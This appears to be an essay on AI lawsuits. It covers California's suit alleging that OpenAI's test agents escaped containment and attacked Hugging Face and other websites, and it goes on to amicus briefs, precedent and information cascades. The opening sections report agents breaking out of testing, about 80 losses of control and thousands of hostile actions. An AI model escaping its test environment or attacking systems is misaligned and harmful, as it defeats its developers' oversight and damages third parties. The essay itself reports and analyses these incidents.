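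OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the incidents the company had identified were low in severity and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. Pusateri's point is a fair one about who should be regulated, but it is a weak legal defence, since a driver cannot avoid a speeding fine by showing that others were speeding too. It could also help Bonta prove that the danger was foreseeable.

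Bonta relies on two bodies of California law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges under this law that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. The state has to show only that the promise was likely to deceive people, not that any particular customer relied on it.

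California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Developers could avoid such claims by promising less, but SB 53 requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework that an attorney general can compare with their conduct. If xAI wins a broad right to stay silent, states may have fewer safety promises to enforce.

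The other theory is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The traditional examples are a blocked road and a factory that fouls a town's air. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate controls puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

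States have tried to extend public nuisance law to modern products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that paint companies pay to remove lead hazards from older homes, because they had promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI's tests are more like the factory than like either of these cases, because Bonta objects to what the company did in its own operations.

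OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company did not injure the public, and that it ended in July. Bonta would reply that the danger continues. He points to attacks, discovered later, on public information websites and on foreign government databases holding health records. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before the worst harm occurs. But the judge will want proof that further harm is likely, and a remote chance of catastrophe would probably not be enough.

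### Penalties and orders

Bonta wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works, an end to the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties. Each defendant would owe $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted the 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire says Bonta attributes to the agents at Hugging Face, each would owe about $44 million. Courts have also counted misleading messages as violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

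The order would matter more for safety than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests more securely, watch them continuously and report escapes promptly. A badly drafted order could do harm by requiring OpenAI to keep every safeguard on during testing. Evaluators often need a model without its usual refusals to learn what it can do, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills. With every safeguard on, OpenAI would know less about the dangers of its own models. An order about containment would avoid this problem.

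The litigation has already forced some disclosure. Bonta's office opened an investigation in September, and *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of that month. In the complaint, Bonta describes OpenAI's response as public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. But the figure of 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told his office, and he could publish it without waiting for a protective order to expire or for a newspaper's lawyers to use it.

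### Why a state needs no injury of its own

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. Voters added that requirement in 2004, after lawyers had used the law to demand settlements from small businesses over technical violations. The requirement does not apply to the attorney general, who sues in the name of the people of California. A private person who sues over a public nuisance must show an injury different from everyone else's, while public officials may sue on behalf of the community. Because Bonta is in state court, the federal rule on standing does not apply to him.

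Other states have similar powers. In the state's complaint against OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General pleads authority to enforce consumer law "in the public interest". Fifteen states jointly demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The attorneys general of Alabama and Florida are Republicans and California's is a Democrat, so both parties are involved.

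Attorneys general are the most natural representatives of people whom an AI system might harm but has not harmed yet. Nathan Calvin of Encode told the BBC, in a comment quoted by Bot Mutiny, that Bonta's lawsuit "recognises something we at Encode have long raised alarms about". Encode could only offer a brief in Musk's case, whereas Bonta has taken up its concern as a party who can call witnesses.

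But the public does not control that party. An attorney general is usually an elected politician with many other cases, and a suit against a famous company brings publicity whether or not it succeeds. Bonta can settle on terms that safety researchers consider weak, and the public would have no vote on them. He also helped create the arrangement he is now suing over, since he approved the restructuring of both defendants in exchange for safety commitments. He therefore knows the company unusually well, but he also has a reason to prefer the explanation that OpenAI misled everyone to the one that his agreement was too lenient.

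### When a court has to decide about safety

Having AI safety represented in court did little by itself to make safety a legal question. Russell testified for Musk, but the jury still decided the case on dates. The employees of OpenAI and Google knew a great deal about unreliable weapons, but Lin only had to decide why the government had acted. Without outside briefs, Musk would almost certainly have lost on the same ground, and Anthropic would probably still have won its injunction because the officials' public statements were strong evidence of their motives.

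California's nuisance claim is different because its legal test includes the word "unreasonable." A judge may have to decide what controls a careful developer would have used, what OpenAI knew about its agents, and whether the value of the experiments justified the risk. These are safety questions, even though nuisance law is centuries old. Bonta could win his other claim by proving that OpenAI described its monitoring falsely, without proving that better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

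If the case goes to trial, a judge will most likely decide it without a jury, because California leaves both kinds of claim to judges. The parties can then ask for a written explanation of the decision. The decision would not bind other courts, but the explanation would let developers and legislators examine the judge's reasoning, which they could not do after the two hours of deliberation in Oakland. A settlement would produce no such explanation, though it could still give a court the power to enforce specific safety measures.

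Private groups are trying to raise the same questions without a state as plaintiff. Days before Bonta sued, four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked the same San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their lawyers include LASST, which led the safety groups' brief in *xAI v. Bonta*, and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. This time LASST's arguments extend beyond consumers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to control their systems and that the possible harms include bioweapons and human extinction.

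They build much of the argument from the companies' own words. They quote Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These admissions are good evidence that the companies knew of the risks, but weaker evidence that the risks are as large as the executives say, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate them.

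The non-profits still need to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, though resources spent preparing a lawsuit do not count. An organisation that had spent its budget helping schools or hospitals protect themselves from rogue agents would have a good argument, while one that had mainly warned the public about extinction would have a weaker one. If none of the four qualifies, the judge will dismiss their case without considering whether the companies can control what they are building, and only Bonta's narrower suit against OpenAI will remain to test that question.

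## Who files amicus briefs, and whose interests are missing

The four non-profits suing the leading AI developers hope to argue about loss of control as parties, whereas outsiders in most of the earlier cases could only file amicus briefs. The table compares eight disputes, leaving out *Raine* and California's suit against OpenAI because neither has reached the stage at which outsiders usually file. The last column is partly a judgment, since a long brief may contain a paragraph on safety that a list of filers does not reveal.

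| Case and question | Outside briefs | Did outsiders argue the safety interest? | What apparently went unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: was training a rival search tool fair use? | For Thomson Reuters: film studios, news media, copyright groups, LexisNexis. For ROSS: ten briefs on copyright | Not as a main argument | What training records a safety evaluator would need |
| *In re OpenAI*: is training on books and news fair use? (undecided) | For the plaintiffs: publishers, unions, writers. For the defendants: technology trade groups, libraries, digital-rights groups. For neither: scholars and others | Broad: not a main theme. Narrow: no sign of it | Whether rules on data sources would help anyone test models for danger |
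| *Garcia*: is chatbot output speech, and is the app a product? | For Garcia: youth groups. For an early appeal: free-speech and industry groups, whose briefs the judge refused | Broad: yes. Narrow: no sign of it | Whether a state could require chatbots to refuse requests about weapons |
| *California v. Meta*: can a company appeal as soon as it loses a Section 230 motion? | For the states: other states, privacy and child-safety groups. For Meta: none | Groups that defend the broad interest filed, on the timing of appeals | What the ruling means for suits over AI output |
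| *Amazon v. Perplexity*: who enters a website when an agent does? | For Amazon: news publishers, a software trade group. For Perplexity: civil-liberties groups, Mozilla, an AI research group | Broad: partly, by defending research that exposes harm. Narrow: no sign of it | Who answers for an agent that exceeds its instructions, and what records it should leave |
| *xAI v. Bonta*: may a state make developers describe their training data? (undecided) | For California: AI safety, child-safety, privacy and free-speech groups. For xAI: apparently none | Broad: yes. Narrow: no, although safety groups filed | Why possible victims of a catastrophe need disclosure even if they are not customers |
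| *Musk v. OpenAI*: did Musk sue in time? | For keeping the charity in control: Encode, former employees. Delaware's attorney general wrote about her own authority | Both | Little, but the case ended on dates |
| *Anthropic v. Department of Defense*: did officials punish a company for its speech? (preliminary ruling) | For Anthropic: Microsoft, civil-liberties groups, retired officers, AI employees. For neither: human-rights groups | Broad: yes, on unreliable weapons | What should happen if every supplier accepts unrestricted military use |

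Outsiders argued the broad interest in several of these cases, so safety has had some representation in court. But the narrow interest came up most directly in Musk's case, where it could not affect the result, and it seems to have been missing from the copyright and agent cases, where judges were making rules about data and responsibility. Safety advocates have mostly gone to court when a dispute was clearly about dangerous AI.

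### Repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter divided litigants into repeat players, who have many similar cases, and "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. An insurance company is a repeat player, and the driver who sues it after a crash is a one-shotter. The insurer keeps specialist lawyers, knows which arguments work and can risk losing a case now and then. It can also do what Galanter called "play for rules", settling cases likely to set a precedent against it and fighting those likely to set one in its favour. The driver has good reason to accept a generous settlement, even if thousands of other drivers would have gained from a ruling. Over time the precedents tend to favour the insurer, even if every judge is impartial.

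This describes the chatbot cases fairly well. Megan Garcia sued over the death of one child, and her settlement ended the chance of an appellate ruling in her case. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Google and Character Technologies settled to avoid such a ruling, but companies facing dozens of similar claims had more reason than she did to think about precedent.

Copyright is different because the same groups file repeatedly on both sides. In April 2026 CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, joined NetChoice and a group called AI Progress in a brief in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the music publishers' suit over Claude. In August the same three filed in a copyright suit over language models built by MosaicML, and CCIA opened the argument with the same heading, that copyright exists to promote "Progress—Not Protectionism". CCIA and NetChoice then filed in the OpenAI case. On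 the publishers' side, Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) lists the Association of American Publishers (AAP), the News/Media Alliance, the Authors Guild and an association of scientific publishers behind a brief in *Concord*. All but the Authors Guild also sought to file in the MosaicML case. An association that has written one brief on fair use can adapt it for the next case with little extra work.

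EFF, a non-profit, is also a repeat filer of amicus briefs. In the MosaicML case, EFF (2026) argued that making fair use depend on where the data came from would threaten uses that benefit the public. How courts rule on this question could affect whether developers keep the records a safety evaluator needs, but no group concerned with catastrophic risk has a comparable record of filing on it.

### Small groups with large stakes

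The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with large individual stakes will often out-organise a much larger group that has more to lose in total. Suppose a ruling would save ten developers $50 million each and impose a risk worth $10 on each of 300 million people. The public would lose $3 billion, six times what the developers would gain. But each developer would willingly pay for a brief that improved its chances, while no individual would hire a lawyer over $10. Each person would also benefit from a brief that somebody else paid for, so most would wait for others to pay.

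Justice Antonin Scalia complained of something similar in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court allowed psychotherapists to keep conversations with patients out of evidence. Fourteen briefs, mostly from professional associations, supported that result, and none opposed it. Scalia wrote that this was unsurprising because no "self-interested organization" exists to pursue truth in the federal courts, as Kearney and Merrill recount in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000). People who might lose a future case without such evidence had no association to represent them.

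Possible victims of an AI catastrophe are even harder to organise, since they include nearly everyone and many of them doubt that the danger exists. Olson thought large groups could organise by offering members private benefits, such as insurance or a magazine. Advocacy groups can also rely on foundations and wealthy donors, which is one reason AI safety groups exist. But a few funders can then decide which risks the groups hire lawyers to address.

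### What a court will listen to

Even a well-funded group has to fit its concerns into a legal claim. A Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI over existential risk wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a temporary order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company demonstrated adequate safety measures. Standing is a serious obstacle to such a suit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls lacked standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". A plaintiff suing over the risk of human extinction would have trouble meeting that test, even if the probability were high enough to be alarming.

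An amicus does not need standing, but it must generally address the questions the parties have raised. As Kearney and Merrill note, the Supreme Court usually ignores an issue that only an amicus has raised. A famous exception is *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Court barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, although only the ACLU, as an amicus, had urged it to overrule its earlier decision on the point. But the police search was already part of Dollree Mapp's case. An amicus who filed a brief about engineered pandemics in a fair-use dispute would be asking the judge to decide a different case.

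Preliminary injunctions give safety groups a better chance to be heard, because a federal judge must consider the public interest before granting one. Musk, Amazon, xAI and Anthropic all asked for one, and Encode took that chance in Musk's case. In Amazon's case, the Ninth Circuit wrote about consumer choice and the growth of a new technology, but nobody seems to have described the public's interest in knowing which agent did what.

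### Whether briefs change decisions

For every case argued in the Supreme Court from the 1946 term to the 1995 term, Kearney and Merrill recorded the result, the number of amicus briefs on each side and whether certain frequent filers took part. They used the data to compare three theories of judging. If judges try to follow the law, a brief should help when it supplies useful arguments or facts. If judges vote only on ideology, briefs should make no difference. If judges want the approval of organised groups, the side with far more briefs should win more often.

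The results did not support the theory about approval. A side with one or two briefs did somewhat better when the other side had none, but a larger advantage did not help. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, was very successful as an amicus, and the ACLU, the AFL-CIO labour federation and the states had some success. Briefs by experienced lawyers may also have done better. Briefs for respondents, the parties defending the lower court's decision, succeeded more often than briefs for petitioners. Kearney and Merrill suggested that respondents more often had inexperienced lawyers and so gained more from outside help. They cautiously concluded that the evidence best fits the view that judges use briefs for legal information.

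If that is right, the plaintiffs' 29-to-19 lead in briefs in the OpenAI case should matter little in itself, but one good brief on a neglected point might be useful. But the study shows only correlations. The Solicitor General may win often partly by choosing strong cases, and a group may file because it already expects to win.

Later studies have not agreed on how much amicus briefs influence results. By 2008 the political scientist Paul Collins had reviewed more than 50 studies of briefs from non-government groups and found "an area of confusion", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). In *Friends of the Court*, Collins (2004) found a marginal effect and stressed that amici are advocates for the parties, not neutral sources. Arnold & Porter counted citations instead, and reported that the share of Supreme Court decisions mentioning an amicus brief rose from 37% in the 1986 to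 1995 terms to 63% in the term before its article. But Kearney and Merrill had found that cited briefs were no more likely than uncited ones to be on the winning side, so citations are a poor measure of influence.

Influence on wording is easier to trace. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (2015), Collins, Pamela Corley and Jesse Hamner used plagiarism-detection software to find language from briefs in the Court's majority opinions. They found that borrowing depended mainly on the quality of a brief's argument and on repetition. An earlier study by James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck suggested that amici do better when they repeat a party's arguments than when they offer only new ones. That puts a safety group at a disadvantage if its main contribution is an argument neither party has made. It would probably do best to start from a party's argument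 and show what follows from it.

Connections may matter as well. *Quality Over Quantity* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt, 2013) measured interest groups' power by their position in the network of groups that file in the Supreme Court. According to PoliSciData's *Beyond Numbers*, in cases from 1946 to 2001 this power mattered most when the two sides had similar levels of support. LASST was therefore sensible to recruit well-known allies for its xAI brief, but their prominence may have added little because apparently nobody filed for xAI.

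### Facts that nobody has tested

Many judges and scholars think amici are most useful when they supply facts. Larsen (2014), in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, examined how the Supreme Court used these facts. In 61 of the 79 cases from the 2012–13 term, at least one amicus brief presented factual studies or data. Over five years, about one in five of the justices' citations to amicus briefs supported a factual claim. The parties had contested fewer than a third of those claims, and more than two-thirds of the time the justice cited only the brief, not the study behind it.

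The Supreme Court cited amicus briefs for facts 124 times in its 2008 to 2013 terms, according to ABA Journal's *Some SCOTUS amicus briefs cite unsupported 'facts'*. Some of those facts rested on research the filer had paid for, or on figures kept in its own files. Larsen also warned that a group's name can mislead. The American College of Pediatricians is a small conservative group formed to oppose adoption by gay couples, but its name closely resembles that of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supports such adoptions. In an unpublished update for 2014 to 2018, Larsen found 277 citations for facts, half of all the Court's citations to amicus briefs.

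AI litigation is exposed to the same problem. If a trade association's amicus brief relied on a study like the one Judge Stein struck out on AI-written books, the other side could criticise the study in writing but normally could not question its author under oath. The same is true of a safety group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. More briefs from safety groups would therefore give judges more information to consider, but that information would not necessarily be more reliable.

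### How far this applies to trial courts

Most of these studies cover the Supreme Court, which chooses its cases for their general importance and expects outsiders to file briefs. In its 2014–15 term it received nearly 800, and amici took part in 98% of its cases, according to a count quoted in *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016). Trial judges follow precedents they cannot overrule, and much of their work is deciding what the evidence shows.

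Trial judges also have much more control over who files. In the MosaicML case, the judge set out a procedure for amicus briefs, and AAP's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) noted that a trial court has "broad discretion" to accept or refuse them. In *Kadrey*, after the law professor Rebecca Tushnet asked permission to file, Judge Chhabria told everyone else they need not ask. Four amici supported the authors and two supported Meta, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway refused every amicus brief on whether to allow an early appeal.

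The nearest evidence comes from the federal appeals courts. In the doctoral thesis *Interested in the Law*, Black (2018) found that the quantity of information in amicus briefs mattered more than the kind of group that supplied it. Amicus activity also made a party more likely to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The first finding supports the idea that judges use briefs for information, and the Ninth Circuit's praise for EFF's description of Comet is a clear example from AI law. Trial judges probably use briefs this way too, since they may have fewer clerks and less technical help. The numerical results, such as the value of having one brief rather than none, should not be applied to trial courts.

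### Groups that litigate for AI safety

LASST, which Tyler Whitmer founded, works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology, according to its fundraising page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*. It has also studied how courts deal with research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, as part of a project to file briefs on the subject. It appears to be small, since only one of its own lawyers, Benjamin Rashkovich, signed the xAI brief, alongside a lawyer from an outside firm.

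LASST nevertheless thinks like one of Galanter's repeat players. In the xAI case, LASST argued in its brief that the court's reasoning, and not only the result, would shape the law on AI governance. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation reasoned similarly, according to Transformer. He compared the lawsuit to an existential risk, unlikely to go wrong but very damaging if it did. Neither of LASST's two main AI cases, the xAI appeal and the non-profits' suit against the developers, had produced a decision by late November 2026, so its record in court is too short to judge.

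Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, helped bring Garcia's case and was among the amici on the winning side in *California v. Meta*. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* says that conduct illegal for a person should not become immune because software carried it out. The group mostly relies on product-liability and consumer law, so its clients are people who have already been hurt. But in March 2026 it also joined human-rights groups in a brief supporting neither party in Anthropic's case against the Department of Defense, according to its *Statement* (2026).

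The same groups are beginning to appear in multiple cases. Encode filed briefs in the Garcia and Musk cases and joined a brief in the xAI case. The Alliance for Secure AI also joined the xAI brief and is now suing the developers. The Center for Humane Technology advised Garcia's lawyers and later supported California against xAI. But these groups started years after the trade associations and have mostly stayed out of copyright cases.

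### Is the safety interest really missing?

The claim that people worried about catastrophe are unrepresented looks weaker once consumer, child-safety and privacy groups are counted. These groups often want the same things, such as testing before release, incident reports and a legal duty to control foreseeable risks, so people worried about catastrophe would also benefit if they won. LASST's xAI coalition, for example, included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, whose main concerns have little to do with engineered pandemics.

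These interests sometimes conflict. A safety researcher might want a company to keep detailed chat logs, while a privacy group wants it to delete them. EFF values open software and people's freedom to build tools, so it might oppose limits on publishing a dangerous model's weights. Privacy and consumer groups are unlikely to argue for the narrow safety interest in these disputes, where a judge would most need to hear it.

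A second objection is that such questions belong in a legislature. This is persuasive for decisions about how much risk society should accept, because a legislature can hold hearings, fund inspectors and write rules for companies that have not yet harmed anyone. A safety group with two lawyers may achieve more by helping to draft one good statute than by filing ten briefs. But passing a law does not keep the question out of court, as xAI's challenge to AB 2013 shows, and judges have to apply existing hacking and copyright statutes to AI whether or not legislatures pass new ones. Safety groups therefore have good reason not to sue over every danger, but they still have reason to file a brief when a court is about to interpret a law that affects safety.

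Safety groups also disagree with one another, which may explain their silence in copyright cases better than a lack of money does. Some would welcome a ruling against OpenAI because it could slow the training of powerful models, while others might fear that it would increase concentration and secrecy. A group that cannot tell which result is safer has no obvious side to support.

A safety group could still file for neither side, as eight of the filers in the OpenAI case did, and explain how each possible rule would affect records and testing. Disagreement hasn't kept other groups from filing either. Authors Alliance and the Authors Guild both speak for writers but support opposite sides on fair use. In the Perplexity case, most safety groups could probably have agreed that an agent should leave a record of what it did. The claim that safety interests are missing is therefore strongest for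 the narrow interest in the Perplexity case, weaker in copyright cases, and mostly wrong for the broad interest in chatbot and transparency cases.

### Ways to widen representation

A federal judge can already appoint an independent expert, whom the parties may question. In the 1990s, a judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to assess whether the implants caused disease. They reported that the evidence did not support the claimed link to several disorders of the immune system and connective tissue. California law gives state judges a similar power, so a court-appointed expert on containing AI agents could help in the state's nuisance suit. Appointing an expert works less well when nobody has raised an issue, because the expert answers the judge's questions. It may also be hard to find an expert on the most advanced models who has no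 ties to a developer and no public position on the risks.

Judges can also invite a brief. The Supreme Court regularly asks the Solicitor General for the government's views, and sometimes appoints a lawyer to defend a ruling that neither party will defend. The Ninth Circuit could have asked a technical body how to tell an agent's actions from its user's. Inviting a brief takes little effort and lets the court specify what it needs, which reduces the risk of an irrelevant brief. But a judge who does not see that a shopping dispute might affect rogue agents has no reason to invite one. To help catch issues that judges overlook, the law professors Michael Abramowicz and Thomas Colby proposed in 2009 that courts publish draft opinions for public comment. This would delay decisions, and the best-organised groups would probably write most of the comments.

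Larsen's proposals deal with the quality of the information in amicus briefs. She would limit the number and scope of factual briefs, have factual questions flagged in advance, and require amici to disclose their data and methods and respond to significant contrary evidence. These rules would suit AI cases because developers hold much of the relevant data and could otherwise cite only the favourable parts.

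Requiring parties to notify public agencies would help with cases that safety officials might overlook. Federal rules already require a party who challenges a statute's constitutionality to notify the attorney general if the government is not involved. California requires parties to send the state attorney general their appellate briefs in unfair-competition cases. A similar rule could cover appeals about who is responsible for an AI agent. But an agency that receives notice will argue for its own priorities, as the US Department of Justice did in the OpenAI case. Notifying the states as well as the federal government would reduce this problem, because their attorneys general disagree.

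Publicly funded counsel is the most direct answer to Olson's problem. Many American states pay an office to represent household customers when electricity companies ask to raise their rates, since no household would hire a lawyer over a few dollars a month. A legislature could create a similar office for AI, with enough money to follow cases from the trial court onwards and hire its own experts. It would have to decide whether the office could intervene as a party or only file briefs, and federal courts would still apply their own rules on both. Deciding which view of safety the office should take would be harder. Electricity customers almost always want lower bills, but people disagree about whether a copyright ruling that slows AI development would make them safer. The office should therefore have to explain to the court the risks of each possible ruling, including the one it prefers.

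## How hard early rulings are to undo

Even a well-funded office that joined a dispute late would have to contend with what judges had already decided. The practice of following earlier decisions, which lawyers call stare decisis, makes the law predictable, but it can also preserve a mistake that no one would make today. How much this matters for AI depends partly on how many of the early rulings are binding.

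### Three forms of path dependence

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the law professor Oona Hathaway took three theories of path dependence from other fields and argued that all three apply to the common law.

Increasing returns, an idea from economics, means that each decision makes another of the same kind more likely. After Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product, the next family's lawyer could quote that opinion and had a reason to plead the case the same way. Each judge who agrees gives later lawyers another opinion to cite.

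Evolutionary path dependence is an idea from biology. In law, it means long periods of little change and then bursts, each of which starts from what already exists. For example, when judges had to decide who enters a website through an AI agent, they started from the word "access" in a 1986 statute.

Sequencing, an idea from rational choice theory, means that when several people choose among several alternatives, the order of the choices can determine the result. Suppose three appellate judges will choose among three rules for harm done by AI agents: no liability, negligence or strict liability. Judge A prefers them in that order. Judge B prefers negligence, then strict liability, then no liability. Judge C wants a clear rule, so she prefers strict liability, then no liability, then negligence. If the first case presents a choice between no liability and negligence, A and C choose no liability.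 When a later case presents a choice between that rule and strict liability, B and C choose strict liability. But if the first case had presented a choice between negligence and strict liability, the same judges with the same preferences would have ended with no liability, because A and B would have chosen negligence and A and C would later have replaced it. Stare decisis makes the order matter more, because courts seldom reopen a comparison they have already made.

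Hathaway concluded that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. AI is a plausible candidate because the technology changes so quickly. But most AI rulings so far come from trial judges, whose decisions don't bind other judges, so there is little formal stare decisis to relax.

### How judges could follow one another into error

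A judge who is free to disagree may still follow earlier judges because they might have noticed something she missed. Economists call the result an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews thirty years of work on it. In a 1999 article on "precedential cascades", the law professor Eric Talley examined whether the same thing happens in courts.

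Suppose a series of judges all face the same yes-or-no question, such as whether training on copyrighted books is fair use, and the question has a right answer. Each judge's private view is right 60% of the time. She can see how earlier judges ruled but not what they privately thought. When the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own view.

The first judge rules as she thinks. The second judge does too, because if he disagrees with her, the two views cancel out and he falls back on his own. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In the remaining 0.48 of cases they split, and the third judge is in the same position as the first.

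If the first two judges agree, a third who privately disagrees is outnumbered two to one. All three are equally reliable, so the odds are 60 to 40 that the others are right, and she follows them. The fourth judge knows she would have followed them whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her ruling and follows the first two as well. Twenty unanimous rulings may therefore reflect only two independent judgments.

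If two rulings split, the question stays open until a later pair agrees, so the chance of settling on the wrong rule is the chance of two wrong rulings divided by the chance of two matching ones. If each judge is right 60% of the time, that is 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. If each is right 70% of the time, it is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. By comparison, if 101 judges who were each right 60% of the time decided without seeing anyone else's views, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. In the version Bikhchandani and colleagues use, a judge whose view exactly offsets the earlier ruling tosses a coin. The second ruling may then match the first by luck, which raises the 31% to about 37%.

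A slightly more expert first judge can make the outcome worse, because everyone may defer to her at once, leaving the rule resting on a single opinion. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from least to most senior. An overconfident judge can be useful because he follows his own judgment when others would defer, which gives later judges another independent view.

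Talley concluded that the conditions needed for courts to behave this way are implausible in most cases, as Solow-Niederman notes. One reason is that judges publish opinions as well as results, so a later judge can see that an earlier ruling relied on a weak argument or on a fact missing from her own case. Judges also seldom face exactly the same question, and a higher court can correct them.

These are good reasons, but they depend on judges having time to read closely. A busy judge may give more weight to the number of rulings on each side than to their reasoning. In theory, one new fact can end a cascade because it rests on so little evidence. A judicial cascade could last longer, because the Supreme Court has little reason to hear a question on which the lower courts agree, and Schauer's selection effect means that few challenges to a settled rule reach any court.

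### The copyright rulings as a test

By the end of June 2025, three federal judges had ruled on fair use and AI training. Judge Bibas ruled against ROSS, while Judges Alsup and Chhabria mostly ruled for developers. Developers were ahead two to one on results, but a judge who read the opinions would have seen that Chhabria ruled for Meta while explaining how the next authors to sue might win. He also rejected part of Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it. These rulings are much closer to Talley's account than to a cascade.

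Bibas reversed his own earlier ruling, and he acknowledged that the two issues he sent to the appeals court were "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

Solow-Niederman had warned that the ROSS case might influence rulings in chatbot cases that it did not resemble. The Third Circuit reduced that risk by stressing that its ruling was not about generative AI. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had noted that the case also differed because the legal summaries were not very creative.

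The same appeal shows that a court can decline to extend even its own recent precedent. In April 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously decided a fair-use case about UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes. ROSS's lawyer told the judges at the June argument that this decision required them to reverse Bibas's ruling "summarily" (transcript, Third Circuit, 2026), but they affirmed it.

The court distinguished generative AI, but people still applied the ruling to it. Nine days later, Madigan (2026) published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* on behalf of the Copyright Alliance. Solow-Niederman had predicted that a loss for ROSS might lead other developers to settle or abandon their plans. There is little sign of that yet. OpenAI is still fighting its case, although two months is a short time to judge.

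Chhabria's theory of market dilution is better evidence for path dependence. It did not decide *Kadrey* and bound nobody in California, yet it has become a main subject of argument in the OpenAI case in New York, where at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs discuss it. Only 29 of the 56 support the plaintiffs, so at least 15 of the 44 came from supporters of OpenAI or from filers who took neither side.

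That shows how much attention the theory has received, but many of those briefs attack it. Some of the credit may also belong to the Copyright Office, which raised market dilution in its May 2025 report, a month before Chhabria ruled. If Judge Stein accepts the theory, it could spread beyond AI. Authors Alliance warned him, in a passage Kang quotes, that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it".

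### Which rulings would be hardest to change

How hard a ruling is to undo depends on the court, the stage of the case, and how many other parts of the law rely on it. Bell calls this last factor embeddedness in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*. None of the AI rulings is deeply embedded yet. The table ranks eight rulings roughly from hardest to easiest to undo; these ratings are judgment calls.

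| Ruling | Court and stage | Breadth | What could change it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *California v. Meta*: no immediate appeal after losing a Section 230 motion | Appeals court, on a pure question of law | Broad: any Section 230 defendant in the circuit's federal courts | A larger panel, the Supreme Court or Congress | High |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: training a rival search tool was not fair use | Appeals court, after summary judgment | Narrow: a direct competitor and no generated text | A larger panel, the Supreme Court or Congress | High for similar tools, low for chatbots |
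| *Amazon v. Perplexity*: the user, not the developer, entered the website | Appeals court, preliminary injunction | Narrow: one statute and one design of agent | New evidence, a different agent, or any of the above | Medium |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training on books was fair use | Trial court, summary judgment, then settlement | Broad on training | Any other judge may disagree | Low |
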